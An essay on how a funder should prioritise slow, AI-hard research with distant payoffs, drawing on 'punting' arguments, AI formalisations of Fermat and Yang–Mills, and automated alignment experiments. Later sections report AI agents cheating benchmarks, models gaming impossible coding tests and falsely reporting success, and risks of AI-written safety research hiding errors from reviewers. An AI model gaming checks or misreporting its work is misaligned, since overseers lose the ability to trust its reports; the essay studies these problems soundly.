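# How to prioritise slow research that AI does poorly and whose payoff is far off

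## The question and the three options

Research prioritisation means deciding which questions deserve people and money, and in what order. Progress in artificial intelligence has complicated it. If AI systems will soon do much of the world's research, they will answer some of today's questions better and more cheaply in a few years, and it may be sensible to leave those questions to them. That reasoning is easy to apply to research AI already does well, but much harder to apply to research that takes years of thought, that AI does poorly, and that would pay off only in the distant future. Two examples are the theory of what an agent is (what separates a thing that pursues goals from one that merely reacts) and the moral status of digital minds (whether an AI system could have interests that count for their own sake).

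Suppose a funder has money for ten researchers. One applicant wants to work on the theory of agency. She expects the work to take about twenty years, has found AI systems of little use for it, and thinks the results will matter mostly for machines far more capable than today's. The other applicants have projects that would finish within two years and bear on decisions that companies and governments are about to make. The funder could fund her, fund a tenth short project instead, or fund someone to make AI systems better at her kind of thinking.

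Money may be the smaller part of that decision. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from its main funding partner in 2026, but was short of staff to find and develop projects. The forum post *Is AI welfare work puntable?* (OscarD, 2026) likewise describes a community with plenty of money and a more serious shortage of talent. Supporting the theorist therefore mostly means giving up whatever else she would have done with those years.

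### The just-in-time argument

*Which questions can't we punt?* (Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, 2026) makes the fullest case for turning her down. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 February 2026. The post is about AI strategy, the study of how that transition will unfold and what people should do about it, but much of the reasoning applies to any research that AI might one day do.

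There are more open questions than researchers have time for, so work on one displaces work on another. Vaintrob and her co-authors predict that at some point AI systems, along with the extra human attention that AI will by then attract, will give humanity far more capacity for this research than it has now. Work a person adds today may therefore turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less than it seemed, because the later effort would have answered the same questions anyway. The exceptions are work that helps before the new capacity arrives and work that makes the AI help come sooner or in a better form. They conclude that strategy researchers should give priority to whatever will inform decisions that cannot wait, even when some postponed question matters more in the end. They call a question "puntable" if people can leave it for later because better-placed people or AI systems will answer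 it before anyone needs the answer.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Ten researchers working for five years put in fifty years of labour. If research capacity then rises a hundredfold and the question keeps its share, the equivalent of a thousand researchers will put in fifty years of labour every eighteen days. On those figures, the first five years of work hardly seem worthwhile.

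But the calculation holds only if the work can be divided, so that a thousand people could each take a thousandth of the problem. That is nearly true of a literature survey, but not of a theory in which each idea depends on the one before. Such work has a long serial time, which is the calendar time it needs however many people join it.

Vaintrob and colleagues also assume that AI progress will be fairly continuous, so that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding large ones. Without some continuity, there might be no period when AI can help with the hardest problems before they arrive. They also assume that people closer in time to a problem will see it better. They call the difficulty of seeing what a distant problem will require "nearsightedness", and it makes early work more likely to be misdirected. It also makes them sceptical of picturing a very late stage of the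 AI transition and reasoning backwards to what people should do now. That future is too different from the present, and the reasoning would have to pass through too many eras with too many options in each.

In practice, the paper therefore postpones questions about late stages by default, and takes one up only when there is an active reason to think it timely. It is not enough for a field to be important and neglected. The paper contrasts this demanding rule with three other approaches that it suggests people sometimes adopt. Some people believe the strategy is basically settled and only the implementation is left. Some think hard about the whole of the future and follow the arguments to whatever will eventually matter most. Others feel clueless and follow their curiosity. A funder who thought mainly about the far future, or who followed curiosity, might well hire the theorist of agency.

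They want more strategy work, including a good share of their own, to take the just-in-time view, but they don't claim that everyone should adopt it. Even when a question looks like it can wait, they often recommend a low-effort first attempt at an answer, partly in case that judgement is wrong. They also point out that even deep into a period of very rapid AI progress, there will still be a reason to put off whatever can wait, because waiting a little longer will bring more and better labour.

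### The early period

Everything here depends on when the extra capacity arrives. Vaintrob and colleagues call the time before it the early part of the AI transition, or the early period. It ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, which gives the new capacity time to produce some results. They guess that this will take about 5 years, with a range of something like 1.5 to 15. Counted from February 2026, that means early 2031, with a range from August 2027 to 2041.

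They describe the figure as an eyeballed guess. Opinion has since moved. In Forethought's newsletter of 18 November 2026, Tom Davidson wrote about recent updates towards shorter timelines, meaning earlier forecast dates for advanced AI. He added that many people had missed that these updates also make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, more likely. That is a reason to lean towards the lower half of the range.

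It is not a reason to lean all the way. The definition refers to strategic research, not AI ability in general, so a system could transform software or mathematics without ending the early period. The authors say they don't know the order in which capabilities will come. If AI becomes capable of strategic research late in that order, much will happen during the early period, and people will have to face it with roughly the understanding they can build for themselves. If that capability comes early, the period will be short and comparatively uneventful. A funder considering a slow project would want to take both possibilities into account, since a project that makes sense with fifteen years to run may not make sense with eighteen months.

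### Why slow, hard research fits badly

An AI grantmaker who commented on the post agreed with most of it, but added that it seems hard to know how to prioritise work that is slow, not urgent and hard for AIs, other than by trying to make AIs better at it. The commenter put a question mark after "not urgent", which is reasonable because urgency depends on how long the work takes as well as on when people need the result. Research that takes thirty years has to start now if its answer will matter in thirty years.

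The features of this research support different conclusions about its priority. The just-in-time argument relies on abundant later labour, but for a question that AI handles badly, that labour may come late or not at all. This lowers the chance of being superseded (written q), which is the probability that far more AI work goes into a question before people need the answer, making today's work on it nearly worthless. How much a given q should change a budget is a separate calculation. Vaintrob and colleagues accept a similar point. They suggest that AI may automate strategic research that takes its basic concepts as given before it gets good at devising new ones. Clearer concepts worked out by people now would then stay useful for longer, and would help people get more out of AI labour that is strong in some areas and weak in others. They therefore keep foundational questions on their list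 of priorities, though the commenter who raised the difficulty doubted that part of the list because such work seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

The case is special in large part because the research is hard to evaluate. Research is checkable if its results can be tested by experiment or formal proof. Most work on agency or the moral status of digital minds is conceptual research, which people judge mainly by argument because neither experiment nor proof settles it. A funder who cannot tell whether a human theorist has made progress will have much the same trouble with an AI.

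Difficulty can also be a reason to wait. OscarD describes a case for postponing research on AI welfare (the interests of AI systems, if they have any), which rests partly on how hard the research is. The argument is that it may need breakthroughs in the philosophy of mind, and that AI systems that are superhuman at philosophy could do millions of years' worth of human thinking on it within months or years. OscarD thinks the overall case for waiting is probably wrong, but still concludes that people should mostly defer the hard technical and philosophical part, since they are unlikely to get far without such AI systems.

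One writer treats difficulty as a reason to start and another treats it as a reason to wait, but they disagree less than they seem to because they are making different comparisons.

If AI does a piece of research poorly, that is a reason to start early only if people can do it better than the AI systems that will exist before anyone needs the answer. If people can't answer the question either, starting early helps little.

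Slowness, one of the three features, is a reason to start research early, but it can also mean the results arrive too late to be of use. Vaintrob and colleagues give the example of how entities of vastly different scales, in mental capacity or physical extent, could relate to each other in healthy ways. The answer may not matter until much later, but reaching it could take new theory and a lot of serial time, so they think people may need to begin now. In a footnote, they also allow that foundational questions about the immediate future should perhaps drop off the list, because the answers would take too long to have an effect.

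The theorist's twenty years of work raise the same problem. When the early period ends, she will be 7.5 per cent of the way through if it lasted 1.5 years, 25 per cent if it lasted 5, and 75 per cent if it lasted 15. Because she won't have finished in any of these cases, her value to the funder depends a good deal on groundwork, meaning unfinished work such as problem statements, concepts, partial results and data that later researchers, human or AI, can continue.

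Finally, a far-off payoff favours waiting, because it gives AI more time to catch up and makes nearsightedness worse. But people may need the answer before the payoff arrives. One reason is lead time, the time it takes to persuade people, train them or build things once the answer is known. Another commenter observed that strategy is almost purely mental work, whereas preparation such as biological monitoring and defence has delays that more thinking can't remove. The other reason is lock-in, when a choice becomes very hard to reverse. OscarD worries that an AI system or a small group of people could take power and lock in its values before anyone has thought properly about digital minds. The consequences would stretch over the far future, but people would have needed the answer before the takeover.

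### Early work, waiting, or better AI

The funder can do the work early by hiring the theorist now, either to pursue a full answer or to lay groundwork. The short project then goes undone, and AI systems may later reproduce her results in a few weeks. Early work looks best when the research needs a lot of serial time, people have a real advantage over AI, and some decision can't be postponed.

Waiting means giving the post to something timely and coming back to agency later. Some work on agency can still continue in the meantime. Besides the low-effort first attempt, Vaintrob and colleagues make a general exception for research on whether a given issue is likely to come up during the early period. Waiting goes wrong if the help never comes or comes after the decision it was supposed to inform.

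Improving AI means paying people to make AI systems better at conceptual research. This was the only approach the commenter could see, and the just-in-time argument already allows for it, since work that hastens or improves AI help is not discounted. It would remove one of the causes of the problem. But people have to be able to recognise good conceptual work before they can train or test a system to produce it. The same commenter suggested that they may learn this by doing some puntable research, much as it is easier to hire for a job one knows how to do, and that the results might even serve as training data.

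If that is right, hiring the theorist is partly a way of improving AI, so the funder has less need to choose between the two. The funder could also split the ten posts. One person could work on agency and help a second build tests of conceptual reasoning, while the other eight take the short projects.

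## Checking whether the research is really slow and really hard for AI

The theorist of agency has told the funder that her work will take about twenty years and that AI systems are of little use for it. Either claim can be true without the other. A study that follows people from the age of fifty to the age of eighty takes thirty years, though an AI system could do most of the analysis. Deciding whether one published argument about machine consciousness is sound might take a philosopher an afternoon, and an AI system might still do it badly. So the funder has to check the two claims separately. In both cases, why the work is slow or hard for AI matters more than whether it is, because better AI removes some causes but not others.

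### Why the work is slow

One test is to imagine the theorist had a hundred equally good colleagues starting tomorrow, and ask what would still delay them.

If the answer is "not much", the work was slow because few people could do it. For example, physicists use the Yang–Mills equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and mathematicians wanted a proof that the theory is sound without simplifying approximations. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed techniques that pointed towards a proof, but the programme was very complicated and nobody finished it until October 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model did so by building on his techniques. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done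 by the 1990s". Once AI can do the work, this cause disappears, because a developer can run as many copies as it can pay for.

The hundred colleagues might instead spend their time waiting for one another. Someone has to propose a definition of an agent before anyone can prove theorems about it, and the theorems then show what is wrong with the definition. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares models this serial time. Better AI doesn't change the order of the steps but can make each one much shorter, so a machine may need less time for dependent steps that would take a person twenty years.

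Research might also be slow because it has to wait for something to happen in the world. In the study of ageing, nobody can learn what share of a group of fifty-year-olds will develop dementia by eighty until the group reaches eighty. AI might find an early marker that predicts the outcome, perhaps in the blood at fifty-five, but someone has to wait for the outcome at least once to find out whether the marker works. Old samples and records shorten the wait only if somebody began collecting them decades ago. Otherwise, starting the study five years late delays its results by five years, however good AI has become in the meantime. A little of the research on digital minds also has to wait. We can't find out how people who grew up with AI companions will regard them at forty until those people are forty.

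Most projects mix these causes, and a rough formula helps to separate them. Let *c* be the years of waiting that no amount of thinking can shorten, *w* the years of thinking, and *s* the number of times faster AI makes the thinking. The project then takes

*T* = *c* + *w*/*s*

years. Suppose the theorist's twenty years consist of two years of unavoidable waiting and eighteen of thought. If AI speeds up the thought tenfold, she needs 3.8 years. An ageing study with thirty years of waiting and two of analysis falls from 32 years to 30.2. Both projects looked slow, but only the ageing study stays slow. The theorist's case depends almost wholly on *s*, and *s* stays near 1 for as long as AI is bad at her kind of thinking.

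### Why the work is hard for AI

Developers train AI systems to do a kind of work largely by showing them good examples and grading their attempts. Research can be hard for AI because there is no way to grade its attempts, because there are few good examples, or because the research needs concepts that the examples don't contain.

The problem of marking has had the most attention. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as intended.) Some research has a number that should go up, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology, physics and pure mathematics, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is correct. The rest is conceptual research, where people have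 to rely on "just thinking about it". His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress. He is therefore more hopeful about automating the empirical part of alignment research than the conceptual part.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between AI being unable to do top-level research and people failing to get such research from an AI that could do it. A funder who hears that AI is bad at philosophy should ask which the speaker means. Good research is of little use if nobody can tell it from bad research, whether a person or an AI produced it.

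One objection is that ordinary science also involves a lot of conceptual work. Physicists have to decide which hypotheses deserve an experiment and what a result implies, and measurements alone don't settle either question. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, despite a lack of evidence for it. They also point out that research tasks that look mechanical involve many small judgements. For example, someone who tests an AI system for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the system did.

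The objection is right about how science works, but part of the distinction still holds. The physicists were wrong about the aether, and they gave it up because of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A bad concept in physics eventually leads to a failed prediction, whereas nobody may ever discover a bad concept in the theory of moral status. So the distinction is between research where somebody would find out about a mistake and research where nobody would, though a good deal of research falls in between (Bowkis and colleagues put psychology there). The theory of agency includes both kinds. We can check a theorem about agents like any other theorem, but we can't check in the same way whether its definition captures what we meant by an agent.

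If ordinary science contains conceptual work, AI systems that learn to do ordinary science will get some practice at it, and the skill might carry over. That possibility also favours waiting, though nobody can count on it yet.

Scarce examples are less of an obstacle for AI when something can check its work. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, a talk given on 8 April, Kevin Buzzard (2026) describes the situation in 2023 for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The internet held billions of lines of Python but only millions of lines of Lean, and no large collection of ordinary mathematics paired with Lean translations, so AI seemed to lack what it needed to translate proofs into Lean. By 2026 AI was translating them, although examples were still about as scarce. One likely reason is that Lean accepts or rejects every attempt, so a model can learn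 from its own failures. Research on agency also has few agreed examples, but it has nothing like Lean to check attempts. Carlsmith worries about the same shortage in alignment, a young field with few experts who could give feedback.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

That leaves new concepts, and here Buzzard's own project gives the best evidence there is on how such a judgement can go wrong.

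Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a project to formalise it, which means rewriting it in Lean so that a computer can check every step. The full proof takes two or three thousand pages. When he applied for his grant in 2023, formalising all of it looked so slow that he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, which he would assume. The funding ends in September 2029, according to the project's page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. He spent most of 2025 working with colleagues on one space of functions and a proof that it is finite-dimensional.

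In the April talk he joked that he could take the grant money, go on a round-the-world cruise, and come back in 2028 to have the tools of the day formalise the whole theorem in a week. This is the just-in-time argument, and he had a serious reason for not acting on it. AI had so far formalised mathematics whose definitions were simple or already in Mathlib, Lean's community library. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed many definitions that were neither, and a definition can be hard to get right. The Mathlib community took many months to settle the one for a Riemannian manifold. When he tried an AI on a definition he needed, its first attempt was wrong, its second less wrong and its third nearly right, by which time he thought it would be easier to do it himself. He was confident that by 2029 he could reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s, but he could not see a path to the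 full proof by then.

Anthropic started its successful run on 7 August 2026 and had the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 17 August. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems the argument uses. One was the case of Mazur's theorem that the argument requires. In April, Buzzard had set Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a 150-page paper from 1977, as a challenge for people who thought AI would soon finish proving Fermat.

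The agents relied on a good deal of earlier human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* lists Mathlib, a published exposition of Wiles's argument, and the Imperial project's blueprint for the opening step. The agents also adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and one other. During the run, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The eleven days therefore cover only the last stage of the work. Mathlib alone had taken volunteers eight and a half years, and if everyone had put off the work in 2017, the agents would have had far less to build on.

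Anthropic's first attempts at the project failed because the agents lost track of its state and stopped working together well. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of which theorems depended on which. Anyone who had stopped after the first attempts would have concluded that the work was too hard for AI. The agents also overestimated how long things would take. On the fourth day they still estimated that one major theorem, Ribet's level lowering, would take months, and they finished it about a week later. On the morning of the fifth day their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the Mazur argument, which they finished that evening. If even the system doing the work gives estimates that resemble human ones, a funder should not put much weight on an estimate of twenty years.

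Buzzard ran the code himself and wrote a blog post headed "Anthropic has beaten me to it". The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thought the result told mathematicians nothing new, since it follows the early literature on a proof they already trusted, but that he expected new research to start being formalised as people produce it. His funding is £1 million over five years, while the agents' output would have cost about $300,000 at list prices for a comparable model. He has still promised to add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to make a document that lets people explore the modern proof. The agents' code can't go into Mathlib as it stands, and Mathlib already has about 3,000 open contributions. "Formalise Fermat" was several tasks, and AI finished the one that produces a certificate that the proof is correct. The work of building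 a library that people can maintain, and of helping them understand the proof, is unfinished.

Buzzard took reasonable care in April. He named the cause of the difficulty and tried a current model on it, which is more than most people do, but his classification lasted only four months. His later classification did no better. In July he told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a delicate proof of 150 pages, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding material, but in October OpenAI announced a Yang–Mills proof of 1,147 pages.

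The definitions that worried him were missing from Lean, but mathematicians had worked them out on paper decades before. The Fermat project therefore shows that AI can translate difficult concepts, but not how well it can invent them. Anthropic contrasts the project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics. Witten thinks the unsolved second half of the Yang–Mills problem is "pretty far off", because AI has nothing like Balaban's work to build on there, though he said he risked sounding foolish. In mathematics, then, the need for new concepts is no longer much of a reason to expect AI to fail, but the lack of earlier human work to start from may still be one.

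The classification of finite simple groups is a clearer example of work that was slow only because there was so much of it. Finite groups describe symmetries, and the classification lists the basic ones from which all the others are built. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's staff directed dozens of agents, which worked from a blueprint that people gave them and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also found a problem in one published argument and used a different approach to avoid it.

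In 2024, a contributor to a Lean community forum wrote that it would be hopeless to get people to formalise the classification, because the proof is so long, but that AI might soon do a decent job, because the arguments are fairly low-level. The contributor contrasted it with Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs a lot of machinery. The forecast about the classification was right, and for the reason given. The contrast held up less well, since Fermat's Last Theorem was formalised first.

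### Alignment research with a score attached

Mathematics is an extreme case of research that is easy to check, because Lean can verify every line of a formal proof. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers show how far AI can get in a messier subject when someone gives it a score to measure its progress.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of small language models, among them deception, flattery of the user's opinions and leaking private information. For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result, a monitor checked the code for shortcuts, and the agent trained the model for about half an hour. A separate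 evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With a geometric mean, a method that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero overall. The evaluator kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents, to see whether the improvement was real.

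The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning method was the best of roughly 150 tries. In a second comparison, which is fairer and perhaps more interesting for a funder, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. The experiment therefore detected no benefit from human direction on these tasks, although people often say that choosing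 a research direction is where AI will need humans longest.

Originality was also less of a barrier than one might expect. Left alone, the agents mostly copied the dominant approach in the literature, and on flattery 98 per cent of their methods were variations on one idea. When the experimenters accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In open-ended tests, though, the more novel method did worse on flattery and much better on power seeking.

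The experiment also shows that a score can miss problems. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), mostly by agents that reran the same training in the hope of a luckier result, though none of the winning methods came from cheating. A less obvious problem was in the check that methods had not damaged the models' general abilities. The ability to follow instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them, yet all ten passed because the test was too small to tell a drop of that size from noise. Somebody has to decide which abilities to measure and how large a loss matters, and in this experiment people made those decisions.

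Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. Neither this experiment nor the Lean proofs test AI on philosophy or strategy. But given these results, we can't call something hard for AI just because it is research or needs ideas.

### When nothing can mark the work

The most developed argument about research without a score comes from Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically flawed, because people who train an AI on their own judgements will then teach it their mistakes. Recognising a picture of a bus is a fuzzy task without this problem, because people are very good at it even though it is hard to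 specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus.

They consider a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to show that the next AI system is safe. They argue that the plan could fail in two ways even if the systems don't sabotage the work. A piece of research could contain an error that nobody catches. Or every piece could be sound within its stated uncertainty, but people could still combine them into an overall assessment that is far too confident.

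The second failure, which is less familiar, is to treat studies that share an assumption as independent. Suppose five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If their faults are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the 10 per cent risk instead comes from an assumption they all share, the chance is one in ten. An assessor who wrongly treats the studies as independent therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of 10,000, even after reading each one correctly. Similarly, five essays by one AI model, all concluding that current AI systems have no interests that matter morally, would provide little more evidence than one essay.

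Human research has these problems too, so a funder needs to know whether AI makes them worse. Bowkis and colleagues think it does. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Some errors will be unlike human ones. In their hypothetical example, an AI tests whether another model is secretly scheming and gives the test file a name that reveals its purpose. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. Copies of one model share training data and habits, so the problem of the five essays applies here too. There may be too much work to review, and people may eventually be unable to follow some of the arguments.

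The five physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills proof said they did not claim to fully understand it. They accepted the result because they could check that the Lean code stated the right problem, and Lean, a program that verifies proofs, checked the rest. Philosophy has no comparable way to check an argument that its assessors don't fully understand.

The argument rests mostly on reasoning about what training should produce, with a few measurements in support. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models sometimes pass off failure as success. But the argument depends on reviewers of conceptual work missing this more often than they miss a human author's mistakes, which the figures don't show. Bowkis and colleagues are also alarmed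 largely because of the stakes in AI safety, where a single overconfident assessment could lead to catastrophe before anyone learned of the error. A flawed theory of agency that sits in a journal for ten years does less harm, unless somebody builds on it.

The argument also applies to the human theorist, since the same readers can't tell that her work is better than the AI's. "Hard for AI" then means only that AI's work is hard to trust, and we don't yet know whether people have an advantage. Greater capability alone doesn't solve this problem, because a more capable system's mistakes are also more persuasive. Solving it requires better ways to judge the work, or to train AI where judgement is poor. Bowkis and colleagues thought in May 2026 that there had been minimal progress on such training.

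### A checklist

A funder can get through the following in a few days, and most of it in conversation with the applicant.

1. Split the project into parts with different products. A definition, a theorem, a data set and an explanation that people can understand may get four different answers.
2. For each part, ask what a hundred equally good colleagues would still be waiting for. If the answer is nothing, or only one another, don't carry the human estimate of the time over to AI.
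3. If the answer is data that arrive at calendar speed, treat the part as slow whatever happens to AI.
4. Ask who would find out if the result were wrong, and how soon. If a proof checker or an experiment would settle it within weeks, assume that AI can do the part already or will shortly.
5. If only readers can judge it, test the readers. Give several of them the same few pieces, including one with a serious error planted in it, and see whether they agree and whether they find the error.
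6. Ask which model failed at the work, on what task, with what tools and in which month.

Wrong classifications are most common at the last question, where the true answer may be that nobody has tried. The theorist "has found AI systems of little use", but she may have formed that opinion two years ago, after an afternoon with a chatbot. She can check it with an inexpensive trial. She takes a problem she has solved but not yet published, gives it to a current system with the same papers she had, lets several agents work on it for a week, and has outside readers compare the results without knowing which is hers. If the agents' answer is as good, she should stop calling that part hard for AI. If it is worse in ways the readers can identify, she should keep the label for now and date it, and somebody should repeat the trial within a few months.

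## Working out when the work has to start

Once the funder knows roughly how long the theorist's work takes and how much of it AI might do, the next step is to work out the latest date she could start and still finish in time. The deadline for this calculation is the date people need the answer, which may be long before the payoff.

### Payoff date and need date

Settling other star systems is an extreme case. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a settled star system would be comparatively easy to defend, so whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely. The consequences would last for billions of years. Yet they expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Norms that countries set now could still be in force when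 the first probes leave.

The need date is the date by which people must have the answer. It equals the date of the decision that the answer would change, minus the lead time. Suppose a legislature will decide in 2034 whether AI systems may own property, and it takes three years to get from a sound theory of their moral status to legislators who understand it. The need date is then 2031. The law might have effects for centuries, which makes the answer more valuable but does not change the need date.

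AI may shorten lead times less than it shortens research. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) might not speed this up much. If people still make the important decisions, they will also need time to learn the background.

Questions in the same field can have very different need dates. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob and colleagues think it is timely to ask which decisions about digital minds will be hard to reverse. They would postpone asking exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves, provided nobody expects large numbers of digital beings with moral status very soon. They seem much less hurried about space than MacAskill and Moorhouse, because they expect deals about dividing up galaxies to come only after the early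 period, when people will have far better advice. Both views can be right if the agreements of the next few years cover only nearby resources and leave the rest open. If those agreements set a precedent for dividing up galaxies, part of that question has an early need date too.

A theory that takes twenty years to develop can't inform a treaty due around 2027. The theorist needs a decision far enough away for her theory to be ready in time, or a smaller result that she could deliver sooner. Vaintrob and colleagues suggest an exercise that may help her find either. She imagines that an intelligence explosion began a year ago and things have gone badly wrong, then asks what she wishes people had understood earlier. If she can't name any decision that her theory would change, the funder has no date by which it needs the theory, and the ordinary case for waiting applies.

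### What people can't leave to later AI

Work needed in ten years doesn't have to start now if AI could do all of it in the ninth year. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a sceptic who applies this reasoning to everything except alignment. The sceptic argues that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over, making other preparations pointless, while an aligned one can solve the other problems, so people should work only on alignment.

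They accept part of this. Searching for new drugs by hand shortly before AI transforms drug discovery helps only until the AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, though they would like a few people to build expertise in it.

Their main objection is that AI able to fix a problem may arrive too late. A small group might use AI of only intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence might be able to restore the balance of power, but the group would control it. Similarly, AI that can damage public debate may arrive before AI that can help people govern it.

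Some solutions are also available only beforehand. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once people know who has won, the winner no longer has that reason to share, and more intelligence can't bring back the uncertainty.

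Capable AI may also exist for some time before the people who need it can use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention officials held back by procurement rules, and leaders who accept only the advice they already find appealing. The relevant date for scheduling is therefore when people can use AI's help on this particular question and have good reason to trust it. In a field like the theory of agency, where readers struggle to tell good work from bad, that date could come years after AI can do the research.

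All this shows that some decisions will come too early to hand over, but not that any of them depends on a theory of agency. Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples require institutions, agreements and better-informed officials, and a funder could support much of that without settling what an agent is.

### When an hour of work is worth most

Even with a fixed need date, people can choose how to spread their effort over the years before it. In 2014, Toby Ord wrote for the Global Priorities Project about how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. He was concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), much of which he expected to be decades away.

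Of the five effects he described, only nearsightedness favours waiting. A person who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere, or that industry would have done the same work anyway. Her success would have depended less on luck if she had started later.

The other four favour an early start. Course setting changes the direction of a whole effort, and is worth more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as training, leaves more years to use the new skill if it is done early. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for instance by investing money or recruiting people. Serial depth is his term for the dependence between steps that gives research a long serial time.

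Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much as the same work done later. If both guesses are right, working early rather than late raises the value of an hour of recruiting a hundredfold relative to an hour of research. He offered no data for either figure and called for quantitative models.

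This counts heavily against the theorist, since most of what she proposes is specific research. Ord did allow for some specialist work early on, because it can show whether a risk is credible, make a subject academically respectable, or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to raise money. But he counted these as benefits to direction and growth. If the theorist's first two years would mainly show whether a theory of agency is possible at all, she could fairly justify those years this way, but not the other eighteen.

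Her best defence under Ord's scheme is serial depth, the effect he was least certain about. Ord agreed that nobody should save all the research labour for the last possible year. But he didn't know how far ahead the work has to begin, and the examples he knew from the business literature involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord was also working with a longer horizon. The surveys he used put a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, which was then 25 to 35 years away. The central guess for the early period is now about five years. A problem five years away is easier to make out than one thirty years away, so nearsightedness should matter less. Growth also has less time to compound. An investment that returns 3 per cent a year more than doubles in thirty years but gains only 16 per cent in five. But Ord's discount also included the chance that later researchers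 would have better tools, and that part of it is now much larger. Using his figure of one tenth unchanged would be a mistake, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it.

### A model with 25 serial years

Nate Soares thinks serial depth matters far more than a couple of years would suggest. Yudkowsky (2013) had already suggested in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that unsafe AI probably needs less serial research than safe ("friendly") AI, and Soares put this concern into a toy model.

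Suppose that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, Soares says, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four parts that each take 25 years however many people work on them, so the whole project would take at least 25 years.

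If AI arrives in 26 years, the field has one year to spare. If it arrives in 24, the four long parts are each one year short of completion, and researchers fail despite having done 996 of the 1,000 person-years of work. Soares was arguing against people who justify speeding up AI by the safety research they produce along the way. A funder who starts the long parts two years late does the same damage.

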